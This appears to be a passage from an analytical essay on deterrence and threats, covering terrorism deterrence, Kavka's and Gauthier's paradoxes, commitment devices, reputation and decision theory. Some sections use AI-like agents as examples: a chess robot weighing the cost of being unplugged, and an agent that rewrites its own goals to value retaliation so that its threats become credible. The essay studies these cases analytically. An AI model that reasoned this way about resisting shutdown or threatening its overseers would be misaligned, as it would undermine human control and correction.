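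"Deterring Terrorism: It Can Be Done" sets two conditions for any kind of deterrence. The other side must understand the threat, and costs and benefits must sufficiently influence its decisions. It need not be fully rational, and the paper cites research showing that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose strategies to advance them. Deterrence by punishment also requires the group to believe that acting would put at risk something it values more than its expected gain, and that it won't be punished if it complies.

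Trager and Zagorcheva define motivation as how far a group values its political goals over everything else, including life, liberty and property. Not everyone in a terrorist network is highly motivated in this sense. Financiers and governments that sponsor attacks have assets to lose. People are also easier to deter early in a plot. The September 2001 plot took about five years to prepare, and a plan's success is much less certain at the beginning than at the end, so a smaller or less likely punishment can deter people from joining it. Someone who would die in an attack that was sure to succeed may still be unwilling to start on one that will probably fail.

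To deter a highly motivated group, a threatener has to find one of the group's political goals that it can affect. Many groups that help global networks care more about a conflict at home. A powerful state can threaten to intervene in that conflict if the group helps the state's most dangerous enemies, and offer to stay out if it does not. Concessions also help if the state can withdraw them later. Releasing prisoners gives the state little leverage, because it cannot easily reverse the release and the group's members do not fear capture.

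### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

Trager and Zagorcheva's main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for greater autonomy for Muslims in the southern Philippines. The group kept fighting after the Philippine army overran its main base in 2000, which Trager and Zagorcheva take as a sign of high motivation. According to intelligence sources, the MILF had opened that base to foreign fighters at Osama bin Laden's request. A member of Jemaah Islamiah, a militant network in South-East Asia, had taught bomb-making at one of the MILF's camps.

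After September 2001, the American and Philippine governments threatened to have the MILF listed as a foreign terrorist organisation, which would have restricted its fundraising abroad. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah. The Philippine government was also negotiating with the group and seemed willing to meet many of its demands. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence for strikes on other armed groups, including intelligence on its own former members.

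Force had achieved less against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group in the same region. In 2002 about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops took part in an operation that killed several hundred of the group's members. Most of its leaders survived, the group moved to another island, and the bombings continued.

The MILF is a better test than most. It had worked with al-Qaida before, so its later restraint was not simply a lack of interest, and the threat it faced grew because of attacks elsewhere rather than anything it had just done. The timing is less convincing evidence of deterrence. The two public warnings that Trager and Zagorcheva can date came in May and October 2003, months after the group had promised its help. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that officials also made threats in private and that the operation against Abu Sayyaf was itself a warning, which is plausible but hard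 to check. The MILF had also condemned the attacks of September 2001 and rejected the Taliban's call for a holy war against the United States, so it may have wanted to distance itself from al-Qaida anyway. This is also only one case, and they follow it only to 2005.

Another objection to threatening a cause is that terrorists are hard to find. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that many groups have known bases, and that states can find members of others when they make it a priority. A state can also make a group's political goals harder to reach without finding anyone, for example by sending aid to the government the group is fighting or by supporting the group's rivals. Trager and Zagorcheva add that high motivation makes such threats stronger, because people devoted to a cause are reluctant to put it at even a small risk.

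If a group cares only about its cause, making the cause ten times as important multiplies both the threatened loss and the gain from attacking by ten, so the group's choice stays the same. Caring more about the cause makes a threat against it more effective only if the action being deterred serves a less important aim. This was true of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which cared less about helping foreign networks than about autonomy at home.

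The National Academies panel was more pessimistic. It thought contemporary terrorists met every condition for deterrence imperfectly at best, because they avoid communicating, distrust what their enemies tell them and may not fully control their own forces. But the panel concentrated on Islamist attacks on Americans and left out separatist movements, so its doubts apply less directly to the MILF. It also thought the Taliban might have discouraged al-Qaida from attacking the United States if they had believed an attack would end their regime. That threat, too, is to a political goal.

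### When preferences are exactly opposed

This strategy cannot deter a group whose preferences are exactly opposed to the threatener's. In Schelling's words, two such enemies "would just proceed to hurt and to frustrate each other". Suppose the target's payoff is $a$ if both sides hold back and $b$ if each does its worst. We can then write the threatener's payoffs as $-a$ and $-b$. The target will hold back only if $a$ is greater than $b$. But then $-a$ is less than $-b$, so the threatener prefers to fight and has no reason to spare a target that complies. If $b$ is greater than $a$, the threatener would rather hold back but the target would not. There is therefore no outcome that both prefer to fighting.

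Such a target may still wait before it attacks. Trager and Zagorcheva call this "temporary deterrence" and warn that a group may use the delay to prepare a larger strike. The delay helps the threatener only if the threatener uses the time better than the group does.

Complete opposition is rare, because both sides usually lose something by fighting. If the cable in the island case is cut, the small state loses 1 and the large state loses 5, so both prefer an intact cable even though they disagree about everything else. Trager and Zagorcheva think that only parts of al-Qaida had preferences exactly opposed to those of the United States.

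Trager and Zagorcheva also describe how Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, found a limited common interest in 1996. An Israeli bombardment had driven 400,000 Lebanese from their homes without stopping Hezbollah's rockets. The United States then brokered an agreement under which Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its Lebanese ally would not attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah kept fighting Israeli forces in southern Lebanon, but both sides preferred a limited war to an unlimited one. In 2005 Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held, but a full war broke out the following year.

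### The promise inside a threat

A common interest is not enough if the target expects punishment whatever it does. The political scientist Reid Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that this is why even strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time. He calls the problem the "assurance dilemma". Making a threat more credible also makes it harder for the target to believe that it will be spared if it complies.

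In the island game, for example, the small state's threat to cut the cable became credible once its boats could sell the copper for 2, since sending them out cost only 1. But the small state can make that profit whether or not the troops land. The two-move game excluded this possibility by letting the small state cut the cable only after a landing. If it can cut the cable at any time, the large state should expect to lose the cable anyway, so it lands its troops.

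The small state needs a reason to leave the cable alone in peacetime, and that reason must disappear after a landing. Suppose the large state pays it a fee for letting the cable pass, and the payments stop if the small state cuts the cable or loses the island. If the fee is worth more than 1, the small state does better in peacetime by keeping the fee than by selling the copper. After a landing the fee is gone anyway, so cutting the cable is still profitable. The fee must also be worth less than 2 to the large state, or the money it saved by invading would make up for losing the cable. Any fee between 1 and 2 makes both the threat and the promise credible.

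Greater power to hurt can also make a promise of restraint less credible. Trager and Zagorcheva give the example of a state that acquires more nuclear weapons to deter a first strike. If the new weapons increase its own incentive to strike first, its enemy has less reason to trust its restraint and more reason to attack.

A promise to spare the target's life is worth little to an agent that does not value its life. With $V$ at 100 and $e$ at 0.95, the promise is worth at most 5. If the threatener intends to take the agent's resources whether or not the agent complies, the agent may have almost nothing to gain by complying, so the promise has to protect what the agent needs to achieve its goal.

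### Short horizons

Some agents give later outcomes less weight, or none. Suppose an agent multiplies an outcome's value by 0.9 for every year it has to wait. A loss of 100 in ten years then counts as about 35 today. If it multiplies by 0.5 instead, the same loss counts as 0.1.

A goal with a deadline has a sharper effect. Suppose the chess robot's goal counts only games won between Monday and Friday, and it expects to win 20 each day. Unplugging it at the start of Monday would deprive it of 100 wins, but unplugging it at the start of Friday would deprive it of only 20, and on Saturday none. If the threatener takes a day to respond, the robot risks losing 80 wins by defying the threat on Monday morning, but none by defying it on Friday morning. A threat of destruction can therefore work for most of an agent's life and fail near the end. Swift punishment matters to such an agent, even though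 it isn't impulsive, because it loses nothing it values if the punishment comes after the deadline.

A short horizon also removes the reason for some challenges. The robot would not steal money on Friday to build a better chess computer by the following month, since extra wins after its deadline would not count. The danger arises when the gain comes before the deadline and the punishment comes after it.

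An agent with a long horizon may behave in the same way if it thinks the threatener is slow. The National Academies panel thought terrorists might go ahead if they believed their enemy could not retaliate in the short run, even if they knew it could destroy them in the long run. The panel also quoted the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman, who wrote that terrorists "live in the future", in which they are sure they will win. They value the future, but do not expect the punishment to prevent their victory.

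### Threats from an agent that does not fear destruction

Indifference to survival also makes an agent's threats more dangerous. Schelling takes an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist supplies explosives to anarchists in London. The police know who he is but dare not arrest him, because he carries nitroglycerin and keeps one hand on a device that would set it off. He is safe only as long as they believe he would blow up himself and anyone nearby.

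An agent that carries out a threat of mutual destruction loses $(1-e)V$ by being destroyed. Suppose that blowing up its opponents would advance its goal by 6. If $V$ is 100, an agent with $e$ at 0.95 would lose 5, so it would rather carry out the threat than do nothing, whereas a lone agent with $e$ at 0 would lose 100 and would not. Threatening to destroy the first agent is therefore a weak deterrent, and that agent can credibly threaten mutual destruction in return.

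An agent that doesn't fear destruction has one less reason to back down, but it still needs a reason to carry out its threat. In the original island game, the small state left the cable alone because cutting it would bring some loss and no gain, and that would still be true if the small state did not care about surviving. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a way to create such a reason, and credits the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent could change its own goals so that it valued retribution against anyone who harmed it, even if retaliating left it worse off, and then show its opponent the change.

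## Why a threat would be carried out

A threatener that rewrites its own goals to value revenge goes to great lengths to solve a real problem. Once the challenge has happened, punishing the target cannot undo it and may only add to the threatener's losses. In the original island game, the small state has already lost 6 by the time it could send out its boats, and it would lose another 1 by cutting the cable.

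Yet the small state would gain a great deal from *intending* to cut the cable. Suppose the large state has spies who can tell a real intention from a bluff, and that finding a real one would lower the chance of a landing from 100 per cent to 5 per cent. The small state's expected payoff would then be 0.05 × (−7) = −0.35 with the intention, compared with −6 without it. The small state should therefore want to have the intention, even though it would never want to act on it.

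### The paradox of deterrent intentions

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) is the classic study of this gap between intention and act. Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It has to mean the threat, because a bluff would probably leak. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

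Kavka called this a "special deterrent situation" and defined it by four conditions. The agent probably has to intend to harm innocent people to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act. Having this intention would very likely prevent the act. The threatened harm and the harm it is meant to prevent are both very large, and the first is at most roughly equal to the second. The agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka dropped the comparison of harms and required instead that a utilitarian calculation substantially favour having the intention.

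Kavka drew three conclusions from such cases:

- It can be right to form an intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
- An agent that is both rational and good cannot form this intention, even though forming it would be right.
- It can therefore be right for a good agent to corrupt itself, so that it becomes willing to retaliate.

Most people would deny that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to perform, because they judge an intention by the act it aims at. Kavka replied that a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, even before it is acted on. If the intention deters them, the intended act never takes place.

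The second conclusion matters most here. An agent in this position could swear to retaliate, but Kavka thought that this would only be *trying* to form the intention. A rational intention has to rest on reasons for doing the act, and this agent has reasons only for having the intention. It would have to change itself indirectly, such as through a programme of re-education. Kavka compared this to a lazy student who enrols at a good college in the hope of picking up the other students' habits.

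The paradox does not depend on morality or nuclear weapons. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) describes a version in which the agent wants only to minimise harm. Intending to retaliate minimises expected harm, but actually retaliating increases it. The cable case has the same structure on a much smaller scale.

This depends on the target seeing through bluffs. Kavka expected few real cases to meet all his conditions, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, the philosopher David Lewis agreed that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical. For example, when the small state could sell the copper at a profit, it had an ordinary reason to cut the cable.

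### Gauthier's defence of carrying out the plan

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier tried to dissolve the paradox by arguing that retaliation would be rational after all. As MacIntosh reconstructs it, the argument has three steps:

1. Forming the intention has the highest expected utility, so it is rational.
2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
3. Retaliating must therefore be rational too, although it makes things worse when the time comes.

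On this view, a rational agent picks the best plan and sticks to it, without reconsidering at each step which act would then be best.

Another philosopher, Mark Vorobej, reversed the argument. The best plan before an attack is to retaliate, but afterwards it is not to. If rational agents act on the best plan, they will switch plans once attacked. Retaliation is therefore irrational, and by Gauthier's second step, so is intending to retaliate.

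Gauthier argued that the agent had already allowed for failure when it chose the plan, so reconsidering would count failure twice. MacIntosh rejects this, and the island example shows why. When the small state adopts its plan, it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the island. After a landing that chance is gone, and carrying out the plan would only bring a further loss of 1. Reconsidering then doesn't count anything twice, because the state's situation has changed.

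The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed that the threat would be carried out. That seems right for a maximiser, since a plan alone cannot stop it from switching to a better option later.

Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts from two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Suppose each gains 3 from being helped with the harvest and loses 2 by helping. The farmer whose crops ripen first would like to say, "Help me now and I'll help you next week." But this farmer is about to retire to Florida and has no reputation to protect. Once the first harvest is in, the farmer would only lose 2 by returning the help. The neighbour can work this out, so each harvests alone and gets 0, when both could have had 1.

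Gauthier argued that the retiring farmer has a good reason to keep the promise, because making and keeping it is the best whole course of action the farmer can sincerely choose. An agent passes his new test if it carries out its intention and is still better off than if it had never formed it. The farmer passes, getting 1 instead of 0. A threatener that has to punish fails, since the small state ends up at −7 and would have had −6 without the threat. Gauthier concluded that it is irrational to carry out a failed threat of this kind, and therefore irrational to intend to.

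MacIntosh points out in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that this test also rules out some promises. Suppose the neighbour will help first with a probability of only 80 per cent, and only if the farmer is certain to help later whatever happens. The promise has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, so it is worth making. But one time in five the farmer helps a neighbour who did not help first, and ends up at −2. Gauthier accepted that his theory forbids such promises.

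MacIntosh also thinks Gauthier's theory leads to contradictory advice. An agent might best serve its present goals by arranging to be brainwashed into wanting revenge. Under the theory, the agent should arrange this because of its benefits, but also should not, because it leads to an irrational intention.

His own solution is for the agent to change what it wants. The small state would come to prefer keeping the island intact unless its threat failed to prevent a landing, in which case it would prefer to cut the cable. If revenge is now worth 2 to it, cutting gives −5 by its new preferences and holding back gives −6, so it would punish as an ordinary maximiser. It also has no reason to change back after a landing, because it would judge that change by its new preferences, and changing back would stop it from cutting the cable.

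This is in effect the change of goals that Omohundro described. It works if the agent can make the change and show it to the target, but both are hard. People usually cannot decide what to want, which is why Kavka thought they would need something like re-education. An agent that could easily edit its own goals might fake the edit just as easily.

Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, argues that a fully rational agent can, without changing itself, form and keep a deterrent intention while knowing that it would be irrational to act on it. Even if Kroon is right, deterrence depends more on whether the punishment would follow than on whether the intention was sincere, so a target that expects the threatener to act rationally after the challenge would have little to fear.

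### A game with a third move

The island game described so far ends with the threatener's choice. In practice, the target can often respond to resistance by pressing on or backing down. Zagare and D. Marc Kilgour analysed this situation in their Unilateral Deterrence Game.

Suppose the large state begins by demanding the island instead of landing at once. If it makes no demand, the status quo continues. If it makes one, the small state can hand over the island or refuse. If the small state refuses, the large state can drop its demand or attack. An attack leads to a conflict in which each side harms the other as much as it can.

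The table gives the payoffs in three cases that Zagare works through, then a fourth for comparison. The numbers only rank the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the target's ranking first.

| What the two sides prefer | Status quo | Threatener concedes | Target backs down | Conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target prefers conflict to the status quo | 2, 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | Conflict |
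| Both would rather give way than fight | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | Status quo |
| Only the target would rather fight than give way | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | Threatener concedes |
| Both would rather fight than give way, but the target prefers the status quo to conflict | 3, 4 | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | Status quo |

In the top row, the target would attack if the threatener refused its demand, because it ranks conflict at 3 and backing down at 1. The threatener would still refuse, because it prefers conflict (2) to conceding (1). The target expects this conflict but prefers it to the status quo, so it makes the demand. The threat is credible but not capable, so it fails. Incapable threats always fail in Zagare's theory, which makes capability a necessary condition for deterrence.

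In the second row, both sides rank conflict last. If the target made a demand and the threatener refused, the target would back down. The threatener can foresee this, so it can safely refuse. The target would then be humiliated, which is worse for it than the status quo, so it makes no demand. Deterrence succeeds even though the threatener would rather concede than fight, so a credible threat is not necessary for deterrence.

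The third row differs only in that the target now prefers conflict to backing down. It would attack if its demand were refused, so the threatener, which still ranks conflict last, would give in. The target foresees this and makes the demand. The threat is capable, since conflict would leave the target worse off than the status quo, but capability is not sufficient. The threat fails here because the target is willing to fight, a factor Zagare thinks earlier theorists neglected because they concentrated on the defender.

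The bottom row combines capability with credibility. The threatener would refuse a demand, and the target would then be worse off than before however it responded, so it makes no demand. When each side knows the other's payoffs, capability and credibility together are enough to deter the target in this game. Zagare still doesn't consider them sufficient in general, because his theory also covers games in which the players are unsure of each other's preferences. Those games usually have a peaceful equilibrium alongside others, some of which allow deterrence to collapse completely.

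A weak threatener can't rely much on success in the second row, which depends on the target being unwilling to fight. A large state will often be willing to fight a small one. When the target is willing, the threatener needs a punishment that it would prefer to carry out.

### Why modest threats can be easier to believe

Let $k$ be what it costs the threatener to punish, and $b$ whatever it gains by punishing. The threat is credible if

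$$b > k$$

A modest punishment often has a low $k$. A threatener that fires a nuclear weapon at a nuclear power may lose its own cities, and hardly any later benefit could outweigh that. Sending a few boats to cut a cable uses fuel and puts the crews at some risk, which a small benefit, such as the price of the copper, can outweigh.

This is part of Zagare's case for "minimum deterrence", a policy of threatening enough harm to deter but not so much that nobody believes the threat. The harm to the target has to be great enough to make the threat capable, but above a second threshold, increasing it further does not make deterrence more likely. A threatener that keeps adding to its arsenal beyond that point wastes money and may make its threat less believable.

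But either cost can change without the other changing. Suppose that a challenge is certain to succeed and is worth 8 to the target, and that punishing it would benefit the threatener by 3. The table compares five imaginary threats.

| Threat | Cost to the target | Cost to the threatener | Capable? | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal protest | 1 | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| Cutting a cable | 10 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
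| Ending all trade | 10 | 15 | Yes | No |
| Publishing a military secret | 500 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| All-out war | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |

Modest threats are usually easier to believe, but credibility depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. If a small state sells most of its goods to a large one, ending trade would hurt the large state no more than losing the cable, but the small state would suffer more than the large one. Publishing the secret would devastate the target and do the threatener almost no harm.

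The prospect of retaliation by a strong target can also undermine a small threat, even if the threatened punishment would hurt the target just as much. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the large state responds to the cut cable by shelling a harbour, which would cause the small state a loss of 10. The small state's expected loss from cutting the cable then rises from 1 to 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, which exceeds the benefit of 3.

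Slantchev is more sceptical of small threats in general. In *Military Threats*, he argues that military threats cannot be "token in character", and that powerful states may have to mobilise more force than the issue seems to deserve. He is writing about threats of war made by moving troops and ships. A token force would make little difference in a battle, so it would do little to frighten an opponent, and sending it is weak evidence that the state would fight. This objection applies less to the cable threat, which does not depend on winning a battle, unless the small state had to fight its way to the cable.

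If punishing is not worthwhile in itself, the threatener has to arrange beforehand for it to become worthwhile or for the choice to disappear.

### Automatic commitment

The small state could install a device on the sea floor that cuts the cable whenever troops land and that nobody can switch off. This adds a move at the start of the game and removes the small state's choice at the end. A landing is then certain to leave the large state at −2, so the large state doesn't send troops. The small state still prefers −6 to −7, but it can't act on that preference.

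Kavka noted that a threatener can leave the punishment to a machine or to people known to be eager to punish. The altered self in his third paradox serves the same purpose. The usual illustration is a driver in a game of Chicken who removes the steering wheel so that the other driver has to swerve.

The small state has to announce the device in time, because a warning would not deter an invasion if the troop ships were already unloading. The large state must also be unable to disarm the device. If the large state's divers can reach it, the device is no better protected than the boats were.

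The main danger of automatic punishment is error, so it suits modest threats much better than terrible ones. Suppose the device has a 2 per cent chance each year of mistaking a fishing party for an invasion. In a false alarm, the small state loses 1 from the cutting, then another 6 when the large state lands, because its only threat has been used up. That total of 7 gives an expected loss of 0.14 a year, which may be acceptable for protecting an island worth 6. But if the device started a war in which the small state lost 1,000, the expected loss would be 20 a year, far more than the island is worth.

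Errors also weaken the threat's effect on the target. Under the condition $(q-w)C > sG$, a device that never misses a real landing stops deterring the large state once the chance of a false alarm over the same period reaches 40 per cent.

Putting a person in charge reduces the risk of error. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported a launch of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. But a person who is free to use their judgment can also refuse to retaliate after a real attack, which brings back the original problem.

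A threatener can keep its freedom to choose by attaching a penalty to holding back instead of making it impossible. The small state might deposit a bond worth 2 with a third party and forfeit it if it fails to cut the cable after a landing. Holding back would then give it −8, and cutting would give it −7. The state could still investigate a false alarm before acting.

However, if the threat is barely credible, the large state might try to buy off the small state. If both states measure their payoffs in money, a payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade the small state to forfeit its bond and spare the cable. The large state would still be nearly 2 ahead, so it would land. To prevent this, the bond has to be worth more than 4. The large state would then have to pay over 3 to save the cable, which is more than the island is worth to it. Bribery would also fail if the threat were carried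 out by a device that nobody could switch off.

Such manoeuvres may not matter much in practice. Zagare cites Vesna Danilovic's study of how states deter attacks on their allies. In it, a state's credibility, which came largely from its interests in the region, predicted the outcome far better than the coercive bargaining tactics that Schelling's followers recommend. States seem to be believed mostly when they have an obvious reason to act.

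### Reputation

One obvious reason is the effect on future challengers. Suppose that punishing a challenge costs the threatener 3 now but discourages other challenges, saving it 1 in every later period. It gives each period 0.8 times as much weight as the one before, a figure known as its discount factor. The savings are then worth

$$0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \dots = \frac{0.8}{1-0.8} = 4$$

The threatener should punish, because the future benefit of 4 is greater than the loss of 3 from punishing. It would not punish if the loss were 5, or if its discount factor were below 0.75. Again, the threat is easier to believe when the threatener would lose little by punishing, because a smaller future benefit is then enough to outweigh the loss. A threatener that is impatient, or about to leave like Gauthier's farmer, gains too little from its reputation to make punishing worthwhile.

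The sum assumes that there is always another period. If everyone knows which challenge will be the last, the threatener has no reason to punish the last challenger, since no one is left to deter. The second-to-last challenger can see that punishing it would not affect what happens next, so it isn't afraid either. By backward induction, the same is true of every earlier challenger.

Selten called this problem the "chain-store paradox" in 1978. A chain with branches in 20 towns faces one possible competitor in each town, and the competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market. The chain would like to fight early entrants with ruinously low prices to frighten off the rest. Backward induction implies that every competitor enters and the chain never fights. Selten accepted the logic but admitted that in the chain's place he would fight anyway.

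In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt can restore the value of a reputation for punishing. Suppose the challengers think there is a small chance that the threatener likes punishing. An ordinary threatener then has a reason to imitate that type. Punishing keeps the challengers unsure, whereas a single failure to punish would reveal that it doesn't like punishing, and all the remaining challengers would take advantage of it.

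In Kreps and Wilson's model, the amount of doubt required falls quickly as the number of remaining challengers rises. Let $p$ be the probability that the threatener likes punishing, and let $n$ be the number of challengers left, including the one now deciding. Provided that deterring a challenge is worth more to the threatener than punishing one costs, the challenger stays out if

$$p > \left(\frac{G}{C}\right)^n$$

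Suppose the gain from a challenge is half the cost of being punished, and $p$ is 1 per cent. With seven challengers left, the right-hand side is about 0.8 per cent, so the next challenger stays out. With six left, it is about 1.6 per cent, so the next challenger does not stay out. A 1 per cent chance that the threatener is vindictive therefore deters the first 14 of 20 challengers.

A punishment only slightly larger than the gain needs a much stronger reputation to deter challengers. If the gain is 90 per cent of the threatened cost, a 1 per cent doubt deters nobody unless at least 44 challengers are still to come. With 20 to come, the doubt would have to be above 12 per cent.

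These models also assume that the threatener can punish as often as it likes. The political scientist Daniel Treisman questioned this in *Rational Appeasement* (2004), arguing that conceding to some challengers can be rational when fighting them would use up resources needed against others. Suppose the small state has enough boats for one operation a year. One neighbour wants a sandbank worth 1, and another wants the island, worth 6. Sending the boats to the sandbank would show that the state is willing to punish, but would leave the island unprotected. Giving up the sandbank may be the better choice, and the second neighbour would be wrong to read it as weakness.

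A small state with only one cable to cut is even worse off, because a reputation for carrying out threats helps it only if it has another threat to make later.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling proposed that a punishment that would ruin the threatener as well can still be used in a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener takes a step that might lead to disaster, rather than promising to cause one. For example, it might send warships close to the other side's fleet, where a collision or a nervous captain could start a war that neither side wants.

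Suppose the disaster would cost each side 1,000. The target would gain 5 by its challenge, and the threatener would lose 20. Nobody would believe a threat to cause the disaster for certain, since the threatener would be giving up 1,000 to save 20. But a 1 per cent risk of disaster costs each side only 10 in expectation. That is more than the target could gain, so it is better off leaving the threatener alone. It is less than the threatener would lose by conceding, so running the risk is worthwhile if it makes the target withdraw. Any risk $r$ will do as long as

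$$\frac{5}{1{,}000} < r < \frac{20}{1{,}000}$$

or between 0.5 and 2 per cent. Below that range the target would accept the risk, and above it the threatener would rather concede. In effect, the threatener has turned an enormous cost that nobody would believe into a small one that is credible.

The political scientist Robert Powell developed this idea into formal models of nuclear crises, in which the two sides take turns either giving in or raising the risk of disaster. He measured a side's resolve by the greatest risk it would run rather than give in. Here that is about 0.5 per cent for the target and 2 per cent for the threatener. If both know these figures, the target does not start a contest it expects to lose. If they are unsure, each may keep raising the risk in the hope that the other will stop first. The less resolute side can then win, and disaster can happen even though both would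 have preferred to give in.

The range of useful risks also depends on how much each side has to lose. If the target has copies or allies to carry on its work, it might lose only 200 in the disaster. Only a risk above 2.5 per cent would then deter it, but the threatener will accept at most 2 per cent, so no level of risk would work. The method suits a threatener that cares more about the issue than the target does and has no more to lose from the disaster.

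Zagare and Kilgour (2000) object in *Credibility and deterrence* that someone still has to carry out the irrational act. They argue that theorists reconcile these threats with rational choice only by assigning the act to a "disinterested third party". Suppose the threatener spins a wheel with 100 slots and promises to start the war if the ball lands in one particular slot. If it lands there, the threatener still has to choose between losing 20 by holding back and losing 1,020 by starting the war. It will hold back, and a target that foresees this has no reason to fear the threat.

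The objection is decisive against a risk that ends in a deliberate choice, but weaker when the danger is physical. If the small state anchors a leaking oil tanker off a coast where both countries fish, a winter storm could ruin the fisheries without anyone choosing to ruin them. The small state would still have to leave the tanker there as the weather got worse, even though it could tow it away at any time, and the large state would be watching to see whether it did.

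## When a rational target should ignore a threat

Suppose the large state sees the tanker coming and announces that it will land whatever the weather. If the small state believes this, it has no reason to anchor the tanker offshore, because doing so can only endanger its own fisheries.

The size condition, $qC > sG$, takes the threat as given, so it leaves out the target's influence on whether the threat is made. Threateners usually decide whether to make a threat by predicting how the target will respond. A target that would ignore a threat may therefore never face it.

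### A blackmail game

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a blackmailer with information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself. She can predict perfectly whether the victim would pay, and she runs the program only if the answer is yes. There are three possible endings, with the victim's payoff in dollars first:

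- She does not run the program: (0, 0).
- She runs it and the victim pays: (−1,000, 1,000).
- She runs it and the victim refuses: (−1,000,000, −1,000,000).

A victim who chooses act by act weighs the options as they stand when the letter arrives. The program is already running by then, so the victim pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer runs the program because he foresees this.

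A victim who chooses a policy in advance does better by refusing to pay. Refusing loses nothing, because the blackmailer then never runs the program, while a policy of paying loses $1,000. However, refusing would be ruinous if a letter ever came.

Refusing can be the better policy even if the blackmailer's predictions are imperfect. If she has a probability $\varepsilon$ of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, refusing costs $1,000,000 × $\varepsilon$ on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. Refusing is better as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1 per cent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example the error rate is 0.09 per cent, so a refuser loses $900 on average and should still refuse. The threshold is this low only because the threatened loss is a thousand times the payment. If publication cost the victim $2,000, refusing would be better at any error rate below 50 per cent.

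### Choosing acts or policies

The definition of a maximiser doesn't settle which victim is rational, because it doesn't specify whether the options are acts or policies. Causal decision theory and its main traditional rival, evidential decision theory, both evaluate acts, and agents who follow either theory pay the blackmailer. A causal agent picks the act with the best effects, while an evidential agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen.

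An evidential agent will even pay someone who has no power to hurt it. In a problem Yudkowsky and Soares take from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends a letter only if the house is sound and the homeowner will respond by paying $1,000, or the house has termites and the homeowner will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. A causal agent refuses because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

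Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in a 2009 post. An updateless agent chooses the policy that would do best overall, where a policy specifies a response to everything the agent might observe. When a blackmailer's letter arrives, the agent still counts the cases in which a policy of refusing would have prevented the letter.

Functional decision theory gives the same answer for a slightly different reason. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good predictor's prediction and an agent's choice are related in much the same way, because both come from the same reasoning. The agent should therefore ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. If the output were "refuse", the blackmailer would have predicted a refusal. In their preferred version of the theory,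 the agent also chooses policies, but as far as they can tell this matters only in problems with several agents.

Their main argument is that such agents end up richer. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. Agents who take only the closed box average $990,000, and agents who take both average $11,000. A causal agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

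Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the problem is "fair" because the predictor responds only to what agents do, regardless of how they reason. They claim that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they know of, but they admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely.

MacIntosh's objection to Gauthier applies here too. If the blackmailer mistakenly sends the letter to an agent who would refuse, refusing costs that agent $1,000,000 and prevents nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say the agent should refuse even if it knows about the mistake, because agents who would refuse do better on average. That is a good reason to become such an agent. Whether it is also a reason to refuse once the letter has arrived is the same dispute as the one over failed deterrent threats,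 except that the target is now in the threatener's position.

A threatener needs to know whether its target would give in. The target's own announcement is weak evidence, because a target that would give in has a strong reason to say it wouldn't.

### Threateners that refusal does not stop

If the small state knows that the large state will land regardless, it will not install the device that cuts the cable automatically, because doing so would leave it at −7 instead of −6. But if the small state can sell the copper at a profit, it will cut the cable after any landing, and a large state with a policy of ignoring threats will end up at −2.

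Let $f$ be the probability that a target known to ignore threats suffers the punishment anyway if it challenges. Compared with a policy of holding back, a policy of ignoring the threat is better if

$$sG > fC$$

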